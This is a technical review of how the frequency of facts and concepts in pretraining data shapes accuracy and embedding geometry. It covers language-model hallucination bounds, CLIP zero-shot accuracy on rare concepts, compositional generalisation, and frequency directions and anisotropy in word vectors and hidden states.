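A model that always answers will make some errors, however large it is. In 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved a lower bound on the error rate for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose subject the data cover exactly once.

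In an invented corpus of one million statements of people's birthdays, 40,000 famous people have 20 statements each and 200,000 others have one each. These 200,000 singletons are 83% of the people in the corpus, but the singleton rate is their share of the statements, which is 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20%.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the corpus lacks. If a source mentions person i with probability pᵢ each time, and the corpus contains N statements, then

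- the expected singleton rate is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹
- the expected probability that the next statement concerns someone new is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

For large N the two are almost equal, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source would be about people the corpus never mentions. A guess is right about once in 365 tries, so a model that always answers will be wrong on at least about 19.9% of the questions. The theorem subtracts further terms, which become small for large corpora and for models whose probabilities match the training text well.

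The bound does not imply that models fail on facts they have seen once. A model could memorise all 200,000 of those birthdays and the bound would be the same, because the errors come from people outside the corpus. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but one trained only to imitate text will rarely decline if refusals are rare in that text. The bound also has no bearing on whether a model represents birthdays linearly.

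Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, so this floor does not explain their results. Their models failed on many facts that were in the data. The two results cover different parts of the long tail, namely missing facts and rare ones.

### Teaching models rare facts after pretraining

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found that failures on rare knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average. The strongest current models have private training data, so the newer evidence on frequency comes mostly from smaller models, and some of it concerns the effects of continued training.

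Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, chose 100 people and places from the Wikipedia part of Dolma, some common in the corpus and some rare. They collected 9,171 articles that mention these entities, replaced each article with its latest revision, and continued training OLMo 7B and two Llama models on the updated articles. After each pass through the articles, they asked the models ten questions about each entity. They treated an entity as learned if a model's answers contained, on average, at least 60% of the words in the correct answers.

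They report that entity frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned an entity. Common entities crossed the 60% threshold but often fell back below it, while most rare ones never crossed it. In a longer run with the smallest model, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the training loss kept falling and then levelled off.

Their average scores are more even. The table shows the share of words in the correct answers that the models recalled before the extra training, at the best point during it, and when the original model had the right article in its prompt.

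| Model | Entities | Before | Best point in training | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Common | 49% | 56% | 64% |
| OLMo 7B | Rare | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rare | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Common | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rare | 22% | 33% | 58% |

Rare entities gained about as much as common ones at the best point in training, but they started about 16 points lower, so fewer of them reached 60%. Pretraining frequency thus predicts a model's starting score more clearly than its gain. When the prompt includes the article, the gap between rare and common entities nearly disappears or even reverses, so the questions about rare entities were not much harder.

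### Popularity as a stand-in for counts

Mallen and colleagues used page views as a substitute for counts in the pretraining data because linking names to entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation, and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data. Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for using a substitute. They compared their counts of relevant documents across corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, with Wikipedia the least similar to the rest. Counts from different large English corpora therefore rank trivia facts in much the same order.

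Page views are an even less direct measure of frequency in pretraining data, because they count what people read, while models learn from what people write. They also change over time, so an actor who became famous last year may have millions of page views but hardly appear in a model's training data. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

A deeper limitation of page views is that they measure only the popularity of a fact's subject. Questions about a well-known singer's father and her genre get the same score, although the corpus may cover one far better than the other. Thousands of pages may mention her without naming her father. This may be why *LMEnt* found that counts of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did.

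Exact searches also miss reworded facts, so *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared model probabilities instead of counting. It used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024, to compute the probability of each of 16,239 test questions together with its correct answer. It then measured how much each probability varied between years relative to its average, assuming that the probabilities would vary more for unevenly covered knowledge.

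Su and colleagues tracked six other models through pretraining. High- and low-variation questions started out about equal, but by the end the high-variation questions were ahead by 7.3 points on average, the opposite of what we would expect if variation were a sign of rarity. The lead fell to 1.4 points after controls for difficulty. Su and colleagues state that their score does not measure how common knowledge is. When they grouped the questions by average probability instead, the less probable group did worse in all 36 comparisons. Their method may be useful for studying the order in which models learn, but it does not replace a frequency count.

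### From accuracy to representation

A model can answer correctly without a linear map capturing the fact, as with star constellations in OLMo-7B, and perhaps without knowing the fact. In PopQA, accuracy on questions about which country a place is in was high regardless of popularity, and Mallen and colleagues suggest that models often guessed from the name. For questions about colours, models often gave the most common answer, such as red. Such shortcuts can also inflate an LRE's faithfulness, so they may explain some of the agreement between accuracy and linearity across relations.

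A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the codes of 800 medical terms in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model's most probable answer was right for 22 terms. They then sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and credited it with latent knowledge if any of the 50 was right. The catalogue has almost 19,000 entries, so 50 blind guesses would rarely include the right code.

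During training on the codes, the model learned those it had latent knowledge of after 2.9 passes through the data on average, compared with 11.4 for other codes. It also learned codes faster when they appeared more often in biomedical articles, but the frequency of the corresponding term did not predict faster learning. This resembles the pattern in OLMo 3, where object counts predicted linearity and subject counts hardly did. The articles are only a proxy for Llama's private training data, so latent knowledge may partly reflect exposure that the article counts miss.

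Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on how the question is asked. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B. The facts came from five relations, including country to capital and musician to instrument, and each was tested in six formats, such as completing a sentence, choosing from a list, and judging whether a statement is true. If a model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could recall in one format should be recallable in every other format it had mastered. This did not hold in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could be tested. The figure was similar for a larger OLMo model.

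They also searched earlier OLMo models and two of Google's Gemma models for the components behind each answer. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89% and changed accuracy in the other formats by at most 8%. A model may thus encode the same fact in several ways. Hernandez and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues both fitted their LREs to prompts that end in an unfinished sentence. A low score on those prompts could mean that the model has no linear map for the relation, or that it uses one only for other kinds of question.

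## Image-text models: concept frequency and zero-shot accuracy

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and captions collected from the web. The last step of its classification is a linear readout, so its accuracy on an object directly measures how well one particular linear classifier works for that object. This makes the accuracy of CLIP-type models easier to interpret than that of language models, where a correct answer does not show that the model represents the fact linearly.

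### Class names as linear classifiers

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder φ that turns an image into a vector, or embedding, and a text encoder ψ that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. It trains on batches of image–caption pairs and learns to give each image's embedding a higher inner product with the embedding of its own caption than with those of the other captions in the batch.

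To classify a new image x, a researcher writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and picks the class whose caption has the highest inner product with the image:

predicted class = argmaxⱼ φ(x) · ψ(captionⱼ)

Researchers call this accuracy zero-shot because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats each caption vector as a linear probe on the image embeddings. CLIP's text encoder produces the probe's weights, which an ordinary probe would learn from labelled activations.

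Suppose CLIP keeps mistaking night snakes for another species. The image vectors of the two species may overlap, in which case no linear classifier could separate them. Or the image vectors may be well separated, but the text vector for "a photo of a night snake" points in the wrong direction. Either problem can lower zero-shot accuracy, and training a linear classifier on the same image vectors can help tell them apart.

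### Counting concepts in captions and images

The broadest study of frequency in these models is by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets: 17 for classification, 2 for retrieval (matching images with captions) and 8 for generating images from text. A concept is a class name, such as "goldfish", or a noun from a test caption or prompt. They counted each concept in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs or so, in three steps:

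1. Reduce the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and index them. For a name of several words, find the captions that contain all of them, in any position.
2. Run an image-tagging network, RAM++, over the images, using a description of each concept written by GPT-4. Count an image if the network's confidence exceeds 0.7.
3. Keep only the pairs in which both the caption and the image match the concept.

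The last step matters because captions often do not describe their images. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if its caption and image had no concept in common. They found that 5% of pairs were misaligned in LAION-400M, a web collection filtered for agreement between image and text, and 36% in YFCC-15M, where the captions come from Flickr users. When they checked 200 pairs from each set by hand, they found 7% and 40.5%, respectively.

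The counts still contain errors. The caption search would match "a swallow outside a bank" to the bank swallow, a bird species, although the image would also have to match to be counted. The high confidence threshold also makes the tagger miss some correct images, and it may miss unusual species more often than common objects.

In every training set, more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the set's size. Correlations between concept counts in different sets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the developers had collected and filtered the data differently.

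### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models on the classification and retrieval datasets. When they grouped concepts by count, the average accuracy of each group rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. The table shows classification accuracy for one image encoder design, ViT-B/16, trained on four datasets.

| Matched pairs per concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
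|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 21% | 52% |
| 1–10 | 12% | 26% | 25% | 52% |
| 10–100 | 17% | 32% | 30% | 57% |
| 100–1,000 | 27% | 46% | 39% | 61% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39% | 57% | 46% | 71% |

For concepts with a nonzero count, accuracy rises by about 6 to 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the count.

To see why Udandarao and colleagues describe this as an exponential need for data, take an invented model that follows the formula

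accuracy = 10% + 10 points × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matched pairs. The model recognises a concept with 100 pairs 30% of the time, one with 10,000 pairs 50% of the time and one with 1,000,000 pairs 70% of the time. Going from 30% to 50% takes 9,900 more pairs, while going from 50% to 70% takes 990,000 more. The formula must eventually fail, since it reaches 100% at a billion pairs. It also implies that additional images help rare concepts most. Another 1,000 pairs would add 10.4 points for a concept that has 100 pairs, but only 0.04 points for one that has 100,000.

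The trend held with different prompt wordings, with counts from captions alone or images alone, and with two variants of CLIP's training objective. For models trained on the two smallest datasets, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many common names are ambiguous, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad, such as "dog".

The straight lines describe averages over groups of concepts, so a count predicts accuracy on any single concept less well than the lines suggest. They also compare different concepts within one dataset, so they do not directly show how accuracy would change if a developer added images of one concept.

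### Concepts with a count of zero

Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero out of their main plots, because a zero may mean only that the search missed the concept. The trend remained when they included these concepts. Models trained on the smaller datasets were clearly least accurate on the zero-count concepts. But ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M was as accurate on them as on concepts with 1 to 10 matched pairs, at 52%.

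The search may have missed images of these concepts, or CLIP may recognise some concepts without having trained on matched examples of them. The second possibility would be real zero-shot generalisation, which Udandarao and colleagues argue these models lack. The counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Accuracy in the table also seems to depend on more than a concept's own count. With the same image encoder architecture, accuracy was 52% for concepts with 1 to 10 matched pairs in LAION-400M, but 39% for concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 in CC-3M. The groups contain different concepts, and the search may miss more examples in a larger dataset, but the gap is wide. This fits the word-vector theories, in which a direction depends on the whole co-occurrence table. For example, a model trained on few images of night snakes could still learn much about them from images of other snakes.

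### Controls for similarity and difficulty

A training set with more images of a concept probably also contains more near-copies of the test images, which could produce the trend by themselves. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, with the 50 million images most similar to the test data removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. Their appendix describes the removed images as those most similar to images from ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 classes, so near-copies of images from the other test datasets may have remained.

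The trend between concept frequency and zero-shot accuracy also appeared in a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend therefore does not depend on the particular mix of concepts on the web.

Neither control addresses whether rare concepts are harder to recognise for reasons other than their frequency. Many rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models that closely resemble other classes in the same test, while common concepts include broad categories that are easier to tell apart. This difference in difficulty could explain part of the trend.

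The same problem affects "Let It Wag!", the test set that Udandarao and colleagues built from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, wormsnake and tropical kingbird. It contains 130,000 hand-checked web images posted after January 2023. Not every concept is very rare. The median count is 97.5, but "partridge" has 9,489.

All 40 CLIP models tested were less accurate on "Let It Wag!", a test set of rare concepts, than on ImageNet. The paper describes drops of up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps between 11.5 and 36.8 points. Larger models had smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs, the smallest scored 67% on ImageNet and 42% on "Let It Wag!", while the largest scored 80% and 64%.

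### Generating images of rare concepts

The evidence from text-to-image models is less consistent. Udandarao and colleagues examined 24 of them and found that a score for image attractiveness rose with the logarithm of the concept's count in the pretraining data. This is weak evidence about whether a model has learned the concept, because an attractive image may still show the wrong object. Human ratings from an earlier benchmark showed inconsistent trends.

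In a small study, six volunteers compared headshots of 360 public figures, generated by Stable Diffusion, with real photographs of each person. Their ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in the training captions.

In a separate test, three models generated images of 25 rare and 25 common concepts, and each image was matched to the most similar photograph in a collection of real ones. The matched photograph showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts.

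### Rare names and common synonyms

Changing only the class name while keeping the same images is one way to hold difficulty constant. Parashar, Lin and colleagues did this in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) after noticing that CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake, despite an average accuracy of 60% to 80%.

Another study counted concepts and their synonyms using captions only. ChatGPT listed other names for each concept, a text search found captions containing any of its names, and the language model Llama 2 removed irrelevant matches, such as captions about tiger sharks in a search for tigers. Zero-shot accuracy was again higher for more frequent concepts.

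Parashar and colleagues then replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym in the training captions. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common. This changes only the classifier's weights, so any gain must come from a better text vector. For a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy over eight datasets increased from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose 8.6 points on a dataset of flowers but only 0.7 on ImageNet.

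The more common of two synonyms may also be less ambiguous. When Parashar and colleagues asked for a picture of a "thorn apple", a plant, DALL-E 3 added thorns to the flower and Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns. Both models drew the plant correctly when the prompt used its more frequent name, "datura".

In another experiment, Parashar and colleagues retrieved about 500 images per class from the training data by caption. They trained a linear classifier on these images, leaving the image encoder unchanged, and added the classifier's weights to those from the synonym captions. The table shows accuracy averaged over nine datasets, where "rare" means the least frequent fifth of classes.

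| Classifier weights | Rare classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with the original names | 52.5% | 65.7% | 13.2 points |
| Captions with the most frequent synonyms | 56.9% | 67.8% | 10.9 points |
| Synonym captions plus the trained classifier | 56.0% | 72.5% | 16.5 points |

Learning new weights from images widened the gap, whereas it should have closed much of it if misplaced text vectors were the main cause. This suggests that CLIP's image vectors also separate rare classes less well. But the retrieved images may have been worse for rare classes, and on ImageNet alone the trained classifier helped rare classes slightly more than others.

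### Combinations of concepts

Even a very large dataset cannot include every combination of objects, so it matters whether a model can recognise a new combination of familiar ones. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test images and captions whose objects each appeared in the model's training data but never all together. They then measured how often the correct match was among the model's top ten results.

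They summarised the frequency of a combination by the geometric mean of its objects' counts. If one object appears in 1,000,000 pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is 500,050. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average. The geometric mean suits a model that handles each object independently, because the chance of getting both right is then the product of the chances for each.

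CLIP found images for the new combinations about as well as for combinations in its training data, and was only slightly worse at finding captions for images. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the geometric mean. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to separate the objects it trains on and that the rarest object limits performance.

Some of the combinations may not have been new, however, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only when it was in both the caption and the image, and captions often leave out background objects. By this count, 89% to 98% of the samples in the image-to-caption test were new combinations. A group of four objects also counted as new even if three of them had often appeared together.

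Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP's accuracy varies with how often two concepts appear together in pretraining captions, relative to chance. They measured this as the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, using only words that occur more than 10,000 times. They then generated 200,000 images, each containing an ImageNet object and another item, and tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy correlated with the pair's PMI at 0.97 and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. A correlation this high must be based on averages over many images, because CLIP's answer for any single image is either right or wrong.

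Image generators may draw unusual combinations badly, which could explain part of this gap, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other items into real ImageNet photographs. On these edited photographs, the correlation was 0.75 and the accuracy gap was 10 points. Training CLIP further on such photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on other edited photographs, but made little difference on the generated images. Larger models hardly helped either, with the gap on generated images shrinking only from 14.8 to 13.4 points across four sizes of CLIP.

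The effect also appears in models built on CLIP. LLaVA combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of the words in each question and its answer, and found accuracy gaps of about 15 points between high-PMI and low-PMI questions on two question sets. LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly appear together.

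The two papers' results are compatible because they test different tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues' captions name all the objects that the model must match, whereas Qu and Xie's model must name one object while another is present. CLIP's image vector may be roughly the sum of a vector for each object in the picture, and the vectors for objects that often appear together, such as brooms and dustpans, may overlap. If so, a dustpan would raise the score for "broom", but a piano would not. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap helps in this way when small networks reconstruct lists of correlated words, but neither study of CLIP tested this explanation.

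### Embeddings that add up

Uselis and colleagues provide a theoretical reason to expect such sums. They asked what the image vectors must look like if a linear classifier trained on some combinations of concepts works on all of them. Take two concepts, the animal (cat or dog) and the place (sofa or beach). If the vector for each image is the sum of a vector for the animal and a vector for the place, then

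z(cat, beach) = z(cat, sofa) + z(dog, beach) − z(dog, sofa)

This is the same arithmetic as king − man + woman = queen. A model with this structure correctly classifies an image of a cat on a beach even if its classifier was trained only on the other three combinations.

Uselis and colleagues proved the converse for concepts with two values each. They assume that the classifier learns by gradient descent and gets every combination right, and that its probabilities don't depend on which permitted training set it used. Under these assumptions, the image vectors must be sums of one vector per concept, and the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and the result applies even if the training set has only 11 of them, a starting combination and the ten that differ from it in one concept.

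Real models satisfy these assumptions only partly. Uselis and colleagues found partly additive, nearly perpendicular structure in CLIP, in the newer SigLIP models, and in DINO, which learns from images without captions. Models with more of this structure did better on new combinations of concepts. The PMI effect that Qu and Xie found may show where the structure fails, since overlapping directions for correlated objects are not perpendicular. The proof doesn't involve frequency, so it doesn't predict that rare concepts will be less additive.

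### Is the need for exponential data special to these models?

Language models also show diminishing returns. BLOOM's accuracy on trivia questions rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, close to the rate for CLIP. Many curves with diminishing returns look logarithmic over a few powers of ten, and Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the trend takes this form.

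More training data also improves accuracy far more on some tests than on others. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) lists results for SigLIP trained on 30 million and on 10 billion images. Average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 49.6% to 78.1%, about 11 points per tenfold increase in data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks, rose only from 91.0% to 92.3%, while accuracy on car models rose from 22.0% to 90.8%. Huge datasets are therefore needed mostly for fine distinctions, such as those between car models.

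The choice of data can matter as much as its amount. Udandarao and colleagues' results include ViT-B/16 models trained on these datasets:

| Training data | Selection | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Removes pairs whose image and caption disagree | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| LAION-2B | A larger collection from the same project | 70.2% | 44.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | Keeps at most 20,000 pairs per search phrase | 70.8% | 46.5% |
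| DataComp | A different web collection | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| DataComp-DFN | DataComp after stricter filtering by a trained model | 76.2% | 56.6% |

MetaCLIP-400M is about the same size as LAION-400M, but the model trained on it scored 7.4 points higher on rare concepts. It also scored higher than the model trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. These models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing the data. Capping common concepts does not add images of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of MetaCLIP's 500,000 search phrases had fewer than 50 images.

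Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, ran a more controlled test. They grouped similar training images into clusters and changed how often the model trained on each cluster, while keeping the total amount of training the same. If cᵢ is the size of cluster i and T is the total number of samples drawn, the number drawn from that cluster is

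Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

Every image is equally likely to appear when α = 1, and every cluster supplies the same number of samples when α = 0. At α = 0.2, a cluster of 1,000,000 images supplies only about four times as many samples as a cluster of 1,000, instead of 1,000 times as many. Small clusters supply their share by repeating images.

| α | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal clusters) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
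| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 (random sampling) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 (favours large clusters) | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Each model in this table was trained on 106 million samples. In a run about six times as long, rebalancing with α = 0.2 gave 43.7% accuracy on rare concepts, compared with 35.5% for a random subset of the same size. Drawing a new sample in each pass through the data raised accuracy to 46.5%. ImageNet accuracy also improved, but by less.

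This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations are that exposure affects accuracy, because it changed how often the model trained on each cluster and kept the test concepts the same. The invented formula from earlier shows why rebalancing can help without more data. If one concept has 1,000,000 pairs and another has 100, the formula gives an average accuracy of 50%. Moving 10,000 pairs' worth of training from the common concept to the rare one would raise the average to about 60%, if repeated images were as useful as new ones.

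*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) found that training text-to-image models on more samples of each concept did not improve their ability to combine concepts unless the distribution of the data also changed.

Liang and colleagues changed the weights of whole clusters and did not count individual concepts, so their results do not show how much each additional exposure to a concept improves accuracy. They also measured only accuracy, which leaves unclear whether rebalancing improves the text vectors of rare concepts, their image vectors, or both. Retraining the linear classifier on each model's image vectors, as Parashar and colleagues did for one model, could help answer this.

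## Embedding geometry: word frequency as a leading direction

Other researchers have examined embedding vectors directly instead of measuring accuracy, mostly in language models. In many of these models, they found a frequency direction, which orders the vectors by how common their words are. A method that looks for a concept's direction can also pick up this frequency direction.

### Measuring how evenly vectors spread

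Most of this work began as the study of anisotropy, the tendency of embedding vectors to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, so an even spread gives a mean near 0.

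Take three words with invented vectors:

- hot = (3, 1, 0)
- cold = (3, −1, 0)
- violin = (3, 0, 1)

The first coordinate is the same for every word, the second represents temperature, and the third represents music. The cosine of "hot" and "cold" is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the cosine of "hot" and "violin" is 0.9. By this measure all three words are nearly synonyms, and "hot" is closer to "violin" than to "cold". If we set the first coordinate to zero, the cosine of "hot" and "cold" becomes −1 and that of "hot" and "violin" becomes 0.

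Another measure is the share of variance in the top principal components. Once the mean vector is subtracted, the first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If 300-dimensional vectors were evenly spread, each component would hold 1/300 of the variance. The two measures can disagree. The constant first coordinate in the example raises the mean cosine but adds nothing to the variance.

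### Frequency in word vectors

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined six sets of word vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, another model that learns from co-occurrence. In every set, the mean vector was long, between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word's vector. After the mean was subtracted, a few of the remaining components still dominated, and the top two visibly tracked word frequency, even though PMI, which word2vec approximates, divides out each word's frequency.

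Mu and Viswanath then removed the mean and the top two or three components from every vector. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose by 1.7 points out of 100 on average, which suggests that these components did more to obscure meaning than to convey it. The largest gain was for GloVe on a test of rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0, although GloVe did worse on one of the seven tests. Analogy accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this is because the subtraction in an analogy already cancels part of what the words share.

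### Why rare words end up together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, traced the pattern to the training objective. At each position in the text, training moves the vector of the correct next word towards the hidden state h and moves every other word's vector away from h, in proportion to the probability p that the model gave that word. Summed over the text, the change in a word's vector is proportional to

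(sum of h where the word comes next) − (sum of p · h over all positions)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and initially gives each a probability of 0.00002. Over a million positions, the pushes on each word have a total weight of 20. A word that occurs 1,000 times receives pulls with a total weight of 1,000, so it moves towards the hidden states that precede it. A word that occurs once receives a single pull, so it moves away from the average hidden state. If the hidden states share a direction, common words move along it and rare words move against it, which creates a frequency direction. The push on a rare word weakens as the model learns to give it a low probability.

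Gao and colleagues proved a stronger result for words that never occur in the training text. If some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the best vector for such a word grows without limit in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the smallest convex region containing the hidden states excludes the origin, and they argue that layer normalization, a rescaling step in transformers, makes this very likely. Any two rare words have almost the same loss function, so their best vectors are close together regardless of what the words mean.

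In the translation model that Gao and colleagues examined, nearly every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine. The model used weight tying, in which one table supplies both the input and output vectors, so training that moved the output vectors also moved the input vectors. Gao and colleagues added the average cosine to the loss as a penalty, which improved translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty.

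### The bias vector in the prediction head

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a more specific frequency direction in BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer language models from Google and OpenAI. The prediction head is the last step of a model, which turns the final hidden state into word probabilities. In GPT-2, it normalises the hidden state, adds a learned bias vector b, and takes the inner product with each word's output vector wᵢ:

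scoreᵢ = (normalised hidden state) · wᵢ + b · wᵢ

The second term, b · w, does not depend on the context. If it is 5 points higher for "the" than for "isotropy", the bias multiplies the probability of "the" relative to "isotropy" by about 148 in every context. In GPT-2 small, b · wᵢ had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word i's frequency in the training corpus, so b points roughly along a frequency direction.

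Removing b made rare words more probable and common words less probable. The KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the corpus frequencies, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions of GPT-2, so b matters less in those models. Larger models may handle frequency elsewhere in the network.

Kobayashi and colleagues removed the direction of b, the frequency direction, from BERT base's output vectors, and the vectors' mean cosine fell from 0.15 to 0.09. They conclude that this direction more or less causes the vectors' anisotropy, but 60% of the mean cosine remained.

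They also trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, where word frequencies differ from those in the original corpus. The correlation between b · wᵢ and frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The new data changed which frequencies this direction encodes. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation in a finished model.

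### Hidden states and outlier dimensions

Linear relational embeddings and most steering vectors work on hidden states instead of output vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured hidden states in BERT, GPT-2 and the non-transformer ELMo. They were anisotropic in every layer after the input in all three models. The mean cosine in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

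Hidden states can be highly anisotropic without showing a visible frequency direction. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, found that the top ten components held up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2's hidden states but only 17% to 24% in BERT's. Yet word frequency was clearly visible in BERT's top two components and not in GPT-2's. They also found that ELECTRA's hidden states formed separate dense clusters, so their mean cosine was low even though the vectors were far from evenly spread.

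Part of the variance is in outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied two of them in BERT base, which has 768 coordinates. Disabling both by zeroing 48 parameters out of 110 million cut the model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates made no difference. The size of the hidden state in the two outlier dimensions correlated with token frequency, most strongly in the early layers for one and in the middle layers for the other.

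To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point. They varied the frequency of a separator token, one of the most common tokens in BERT's input. In one model, they also replaced many common tokens with random rare ones.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After removing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
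| Separator only every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, common tokens often replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the token frequencies nearly removed the effect, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the replacement also damaged the text and the model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. With about a tenth as many separators, removing the outlier did more damage, perhaps because that model relied on only one outlier. They also found outliers in an image transformer, which has no word frequencies.

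*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer language models and traces them to a simple rule of favouring frequent words, which the other dimensions can override when another word fits the context better. But in BERT, removing the outliers made the model predict frequent words more often. The 2025 paper and the BERT study define outliers differently and examine different models, so the term may cover more than one mechanism.

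### Disagreement about the cause

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that word frequency cannot be the only cause of anisotropy. They tested models that read and predict characters or bytes, whose vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. These models were also anisotropic, and some seemed more so than models with ordinary tokens. Speech transformers had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Image transformers varied, and one was almost perfectly isotropic. Most older image networks without attention were close to isotropic.

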